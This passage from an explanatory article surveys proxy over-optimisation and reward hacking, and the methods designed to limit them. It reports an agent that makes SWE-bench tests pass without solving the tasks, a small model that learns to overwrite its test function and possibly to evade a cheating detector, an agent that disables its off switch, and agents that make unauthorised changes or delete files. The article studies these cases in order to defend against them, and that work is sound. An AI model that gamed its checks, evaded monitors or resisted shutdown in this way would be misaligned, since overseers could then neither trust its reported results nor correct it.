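El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The designers' measure underestimated this effect, but its correlation with users' real satisfaction was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest measured satisfaction scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that optimising a measure with a correlation of 0.8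 can still select a version far worse than the best one.

### Curves measured on language models

These models show what can happen, and Gao and colleagues measured the outcome in one important setting, the training of chatbots on human preferences. Companies that do this often build a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements to track the true goal would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. It chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. The smaller models' scores were the proxy, and the large model's score was the goal.

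They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting chatbot by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if both give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their answers diverge. With *d* as its square root, the gain in the goal closely followed two formulas:

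best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit runs out. The values differ between the two methods.

By calculus, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Suppose that for best-of-*n*, α is 1 and β is 0.2:

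| Distance *d* | Gain in the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.2 |

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The peak in this example therefore comes at about 1,400 answers, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, which few people would reach by accident. It is easier to lose the gain with reinforcement learning, because *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

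Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Two chatbots of different sizes reached their peaks at almost the same distance, although the larger one gained less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covered only two sizes, and lists research in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards.

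Developers commonly try to keep a chatbot close to its starting behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the proxy score as the chatbot moves away from that behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting behaviour but did not improve performance on the actual goal. That performance levelled off earlier, much as it would have if training had stopped sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

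A distance penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million has a flaw that earns a million points. If training makes such answers a hundred times as common, the average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0004. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can always reach a high average score with almost no divergence from the original model.

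The fall that Gao and colleagues observed probably had another cause. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause such a fall, so they suspect that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

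Developers can also replace the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the goal, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

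### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. As a stand-in for the goal, they used the share of comparisons that a chatbot won when GPT-4 was the judge. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only cause.

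In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far one can safely optimise against a reward model trained on a given amount of data. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers.

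The highest true gain grew very slowly, in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted clearly better for the larger ones.

In the theory behind this result, the gain is limited by the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify choosing from about three to ten times as many answers. If developers keep optimising harder without collecting more data, the extra optimisation will eventually achieve nothing or do harm.

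These experiments used AI judges throughout, so they don't measure the gap between a judge's preferences and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### How rarely one reward can safely replace another

A stricter approach is to ask whether a higher score on the proxy could ever come with a lower score on the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders.

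In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy is unhackable. If it gets credit only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in the rooms' values depends on the size of those differences. Equal credit for all three rooms is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

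Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may choose any behaviour, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every behaviour identically or one of them is constant. The condition is this strict because random behaviours are allowed. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a proxy gives A one point and the others none. The proxy never reverses the order of any two of these options. But a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C is worth 1.8, less than B's 2, yet it scores 0.4 on the proxy while B scores zero.

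If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, there is always some safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the goal. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts a behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value as a problem, even if no search would ever find it. They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

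Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less strict definition of a hackable proxy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it covers proxies that correlate with the goal under some existing behaviour, and counts one as hackable only if fully optimising it would achieve less of the goal than that behaviour does. The proxy in the example of a million candidates with occasional flawed scores would not count as hackable, since selection at worst returned them to average. The definition can help someone decide whether to optimise at all, but not detect when they have gone past the best stopping point.

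### Which model fits which case

The shared-effort model best explains the RNA, the database tuners and the agent that cleared the build cache. In each case, the neglected property took time or work that the proxy didn't reward. The model is also consistent with the RNA that became resistant to a chemical without copying any more slowly, since resistance and copying speed were not competing.

The Octane benchmark followed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, although nobody plotted it the same way. Shared effort was part of the mechanism, as it was with aggressive inlining.

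Image-recognition leaderboards are close to the bell-curve model, because a score over thousands of pictures combines many small random errors, which seldom add up to a very large one. Sakana's search for faster GPU code fits the heavy-tailed model much better.

These models only partly describe game players. A Civilization player who spends an evening planting and felling trees has no time left for anything more interesting, as in the shared-effort model. But all these models treat the goal as fixed, whereas people in Nguyen's cases of value capture come to want the score itself.

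None of the models fits the Bing bug or Fortnite's confusing buttons well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest causal model, someone changes the metric directly, and it stops carrying information about the goal. At Bing, queries rose because the results had become worse, so the metric still carried information about the goal, but a higher number meant worse search. Anyone who knew about the bug could have predicted this without statistics.

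AI agents that tamper with a test fit the noise models poorly for another reason. In those models, the errors in a score exist before the search begins, but an agent that edits its test file creates a new one. Gao and colleagues thought that the AI models they studied were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

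Raising a proxy does not harm other goals when it uses resources that would otherwise go to waste. The two MySQL settings that greatly improved its TPC-C results mostly let it use idle memory and disk space. The shared-effort model applies only once no spare resources are left and further gains must take them from other goals.

Optimising a noisy proxy is also safe, though the results may disappoint, when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the goal. People can partly check this by examining the top scorers. If they are slightly worse than their scores suggest, the errors are probably mild. If several are worthless, a few large errors may be deciding the outcome, and selecting fewer candidates would make things worse.

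Even when optimising a proxy would eventually do harm, it helps until performance on the real goal peaks. Researchers disagree about how to find that peak. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't locate it in advance, and that under strong optimisation pressure, worse performance on the goal is plausibly the default. They reason that every proxy differs from its goal in some way, and that the difference is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which optimisation stays safe. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

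The second step is weaker than the first. The leaderboard results suggest that a goal can still be rising after years of optimising its proxy, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. But Gao and colleagues' curves do fall, and predicting where they peak requires earlier runs on similar models with a trusted measure of the goal. Developers of a new kind of system don't have those runs, and they usually don't have the measure either. The V8 team discovered that it had passed the peak when Ember's developers complained.

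## Ways to keep secondary objectives in view

Designers who know which secondary objective is at risk can measure it and include it in the search, instead of waiting for complaints as the V8 team did. Harms that nobody has thought of are harder to guard against. Methods for doing so mostly make the search less aggressive or penalise large changes of any kind.

### Weights and constraints

Suppose a tuning program finds two configurations for a database. Configuration A handles 1,000 transactions a second and loses none in a crash. Configuration B handles 1,500 a second and may lose 200. One way to choose is a weighted sum, which subtracts something from the speed for each lost transaction:

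value = transactions per second − *w* × transactions lost.

A is worth 1,000 whatever the weight *w* is, and B is worth 1,500 − 200*w*, so B wins only if *w* is below 2.5. A site that only stores "likes" on photographs might set *w* at 1, which makes B worth 1,300, while a bank might set it at 50, which makes B worth −8,500. The formula doesn't help an owner who can't say whether *w* should be 2 or 3.

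A constraint lets the owner choose between configurations without setting a weight. If the owner rules out every configuration that can lose a committed transaction, only A is left, and B would be excluded even if it were ten times as fast. This works for harms that people won't accept whatever the benefit. For other harms, the owner has to choose a limit, which can be as arbitrary as a weight. Raising the limit from 199 lost transactions to 200, for example, would allow B.

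Now suppose the program finds two more configurations:

| Configuration | Transactions per second | Lost in a crash | Value if *w* = 1 | Value if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,500 | 200 | 1,300 | 900 |
| C | 900 | 50 | 850 | 750 |
| D | 1,150 | 100 | 1,050 | 850 |

A is both faster and safer than C, so the owner can rule out C. The other three options form the Pareto front, the set of options where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The owner still has to choose among them, but can now see the trade-off between speed and safety. Moving from A to D gains 150 transactions a second and moving from D to B gains another 350, and each move adds 100 lost transactions. The front is less useful with many objectives, because most options then beat every other option on at least one objective, and few can be ruled out.

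D also shows a weakness of weighted sums. It beats A only if *w* is below 1.5 and beats B only if *w* is above 3.5, so no value of *w* makes D the best choice, but a limit of 100 lost transactions does.

Another approach puts the task first but lets an agent give up a set amount of task performance to reduce side effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Saisubramanian and colleagues. If the database may be up to 10 per cent slower than the fastest option, only B qualifies. If it may be up to a third slower, A also qualifies and is chosen because it loses nothing.

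All these calculations need the number of lost transactions, which OtterTune's tests never measured. Measuring it would require repeatedly cutting the power while the database was working. A list of forbidden settings doesn't need this number, because anyone who knows what fsync does can write a rule against turning it off.

Designers must also choose a baseline for measuring harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum in which harm is measured relative to a reference action. For example, surgery may give good results on average but leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have.

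People also tend to push up to a limit. Manheim repeats an example of a rule capping airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so crews may now be more overworked than before. A team whose guardrail metric tolerates a 1 per cent fall may likewise come to treat that 1 per cent as an allowance to use up.

### Stopping short of the maximum

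Weights and constraints protect only the properties that somebody has named. Designers who can't name them all may instead choose an option that scores below the maximum, assuming that extreme options are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

With early stopping, developers end the optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. This is easy if they have a trusted measure of the goal and can see when it peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a method for developers who know only roughly how much the proxy and the goal can differ. The method stops training when going further might worsen performance on the goal. In simulated environments, this prevented over-optimisation every time, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

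Satisficing means accepting any option above a threshold. Manheim suggests that salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a fixed target are less likely to steal credit or alienate customers by being too aggressive. But people may stop trying once they reach the target. Satisficing also doesn't determine which acceptable option to choose. If the threshold is 900 transactions a second, both A and B pass, and a program that tries B first will keep it.

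In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a more precise version called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

Picking from the top tenth makes any particular action at most ten times as likely as it was before. If no action has a negative cost, it follows that

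expected cost ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected cost of an ordinary action.

Suppose experienced administrators write thousands of database configurations. One in 1,000 turns off fsync, which eventually costs the company $100,000, and the rest are safe.

| How the program chooses | Highest possible chance of a dangerous configuration | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all of them | 0.1% | $100 |
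| At random from the top 10% | 1% | $1,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | $10,000 |
| The fastest one | 100% | $100,000 |

These are worst cases, in which the dangerous configurations are also the fastest, as those with fsync off may well be. Quantilizing would also have worked in the earlier example of a million candidates with a few hugely inflated scores, where a random pick from the top 1 per cent was much better on average than the very top scorers.

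The guarantee depends on most ordinary actions being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where such a trusted heap would come from. If a fifth of the administrators had turned off fsync, the top tenth could all be dangerous configurations.

The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If a harm requires three particular choices in a row, and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth each time, the harm can become 1,000 times as likely as before (10 × 10 × 10). MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

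Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers that learned from records of people playing three simple games. In one, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned. A program that maximised the proxy made the robot lean over and fall. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, when picking from the top 1 per cent. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, so a designer would have done better there to ignore the proxy.

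Carey also proved that quantilizing guarantees nothing if the effects missing from the proxy can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. The ordinary actions may then look safe on average only because a few excellent ones offset some terrible ones.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Before picking the best of many answers, its method penalises the scores of those unlike the model's typical ones. The penalty also resembles the distance penalties used in training chatbots.

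*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of optimising less strongly, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where there is nothing to exploit. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the reward for writing the tests depends on the program's later success, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. If a reviewer instead scores the tests before the program exists, that incentive disappears. However, the agent then can't learn useful long-term strategies that the reviewer fails to recognise.

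### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A robot that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would protect the vase without anyone having to list it. They also wanted the robot to break eggs when its task was to make an omelette. A constraint against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the owner wanted it, so they used a weighted penalty:

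reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how much the agent has changed the world compared with a baseline, and β is the weight. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0).

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can still reach state *s* and 0 if it can't. If a robot can stand in four places in a room, and each of two vases can be intact or broken, there are 16 states. Walking around incurs no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. Breaking one vase puts eight states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts 12 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, would give a penalty of 1 in both cases,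 so breaking the second vase would add no penalty.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent may try to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated restaurant, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may reverse the good it has done. One agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell, then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have anyway.

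Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. They point out that doing nothing is sometimes a bad baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a robot driver would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Their method also needed a perfect simulator and the reachability of every state from every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a few extra goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

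*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ ÷ *n*) × Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, nothing)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* after the action. The penalty is λ times the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the *n* extra goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose there is one extra goal, and an action earns 1 point but cuts what the agent could achieve on that goal from 10 to 4. If λ is 0.1, the action is still worth 0.4, but if λ is 0.5, it is worth −2 and the agent will avoid it.

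The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which can matter for safety. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent disabled its off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game for measuring progress on avoiding side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, made of green cells, don't affect its points, but researchers record how much it damages them. The agent can easily damage them by accident, since just walking near a moving pattern can disrupt it.

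Turner and colleagues compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They gave AUP no instructions about green cells. It used a single extra goal, which a program generated from pictures of the game taken during random play.

| Task | Points compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | Slightly higher | 28% |
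| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can act as a warning. But they couldn't explain why four or eight extra goals gave worse results, when more goals had helped in earlier, smaller tests.

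They also tried penalising every difference from the starting state. In two of the three tasks where little changed on its own, this protected the green cells better than AUP did but earned fewer points. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

AUP depends heavily on its penalty weight. At five times the standard setting the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. An agent can also do damage while it is still learning. Most tests used the same eight levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, but stayed below those of agents without the penalty.

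*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and describes a way to scale the penalty by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing, so that the weight means roughly the same thing in different situations. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that AUP preserves the agent's own options, which may not be the ones other people care about. For example, an agent that has no use for a colleague's file may lose none of its own options by deleting it.

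Side effects are still common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent had such changes, and a benchmark that checked only the goal would have passed them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with a hidden safety score. Their visible reward rose, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. Using AUP on an office agent would require estimating what the agent could still achieve after every email it sends or file it edits, which is much harder than in a grid world.

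A simpler safeguard is to have a person approve irreversible actions. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 agent mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, and suggests human involvement to reduce such damage without taking tools away from the agent. This safeguard works only if the person notices what is wrong with the request.

### Making the metric harder to exploit

Designers can also make a metric harder to game. Manheim discusses several ways to do this, each with a cost.

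People can't aim at a metric they don't know, which is why teachers keep exam questions secret. But people gradually work out what earns rewards, so secret metrics are best used once and then changed. Retiring a benchmark has a similar effect. Secrecy also fails if people don't understand the goal, because then they have nothing to aim for.

Choosing measures at random makes gaming them less profitable. If a company bases each bonus on two measures drawn at random from ten, an employee who games one of the ten has only a one-in-five chance of benefiting. But the drawn measures may not be the most important ones, and employees may find the system unfair.

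Diversification means using several measures. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school has a reason to cut art classes. Even a rough measure of time spent on art would weaken that reason. More measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, just as a student who can cheat in one exam can probably cheat in several.

Manheim also recommends imagining how people might game a metric before using it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this for benchmarks that test AI agents. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study a benchmark's scoring code, look for flaws and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

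BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. In SWE-bench, for example, agents must fix real software bugs, and a testing program then runs tests on their fixes. BenchJack added a nine-line file that the program loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass.

A coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same environment. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need redesigning.

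On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, the share fell to zero. This is a large improvement, but another attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

A secure scoring program doesn't protect secondary objectives either. The agent that cleared the shared build cache caused damage by freeing space as asked, without tampering with a score.

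### Penalising cheating during training

Developers can also try to stop an agent from learning to cheat. In 2025, researchers compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its answers. Before training, it tried this in 0.09 per cent of cases. It learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it was cheating on 79 per cent of problems.

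The researchers then used detectors to flag cheating, and either penalised the flagged answers or excluded them from training. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and exclusion reduced it to 0.9 per cent. In both cases, the model also became better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

Real detectors make mistakes. When the researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10 per cent of the time, one of three training runs with penalties went badly, and average cheating rose to 15 per cent. The scoring could explain this. A correct answer earned 3 points, and proper formatting earned 0.5. The penalty removed the 3 points, so a cheat earned 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if not. With one cheat in ten escaping, the average was 0.8 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5), more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1, but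 it would also have cut the scores of wrongly flagged honest answers further.

A detector that read the model's internal activity was only about 80 per cent accurate, yet penalties based on it eliminated cheating in all three runs. This suggests that the kind of mistake a detector makes matters as well as the number. Another language model, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training but still caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of cheats. Penalties based on its judgements gave some protection, but it wrongly flagged so many honest answers that the model being trained learned much less programming. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead, two of three runs ended in widespread cheating.

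Another method is to ask the model to cheat during training and remove the request afterwards, in the hope that it will cheat only when asked. Results varied widely between runs, and the wording that prevented the most cheating also harmed programming performance the most.

Three runs of one small model on one loophole can't show which method works best elsewhere. In one run, the model's answers also grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers, so the model may have been learning to evade the judge.

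Runs that used the model's internal activity each took about three and a half hours and cost about $60 in computing. Building a good detector for a new kind of cheating would be the harder part.

### Foreseen and unforeseen harms

The methods differ in how much designers must know beforehand.

| Method | What designers need | Harms it can cover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A measure of each harm and a weight | Foreseen | The weight is wrong |
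| Constraint | A rule or limit | Foreseen | The harm falls outside the rule |
| Pareto front | A measure of each harm | Foreseen | Too many options remain |
| Early stopping or satisficing | A stopping point or threshold | Some unforeseen | Performance suffers, or an acceptable option is harmful |
| Quantilizer | Ordinary actions that are mostly safe | Unforeseen, if rare among those actions | Risk builds up over many decisions |
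| Side-effect penalty | A baseline and a forecast of the agent's options | Unforeseen, if they reduce those options | The agent does nothing, or protects the wrong things |
| Secrecy or randomisation | A goal that people understand | Unforeseen gaming | People work out the metric or find it unfair |
| Audit and repair | Access to the scoring code | Cheating that the auditor can find | Another exploit remains |
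| Penalties in training | A detector | Cheating that the detector recognises | The model evades the detector |

Methods meant to cover unforeseen harms still require some information about what people value. In the build-cache example, the agent could delete either the other team's file or 910 old ones. If it can't restore deleted files, deleting one makes half of the cache's possible states unreachable, and deleting 910 makes almost all of them unreachable. Relative reachability, which counts every state equally, would therefore favour deleting the other team's file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states differently and learning the weights from people. The agent would then need to learn that the other team's file matters more than the 910 old ones, which a person would also need to know to write a rule protecting it.
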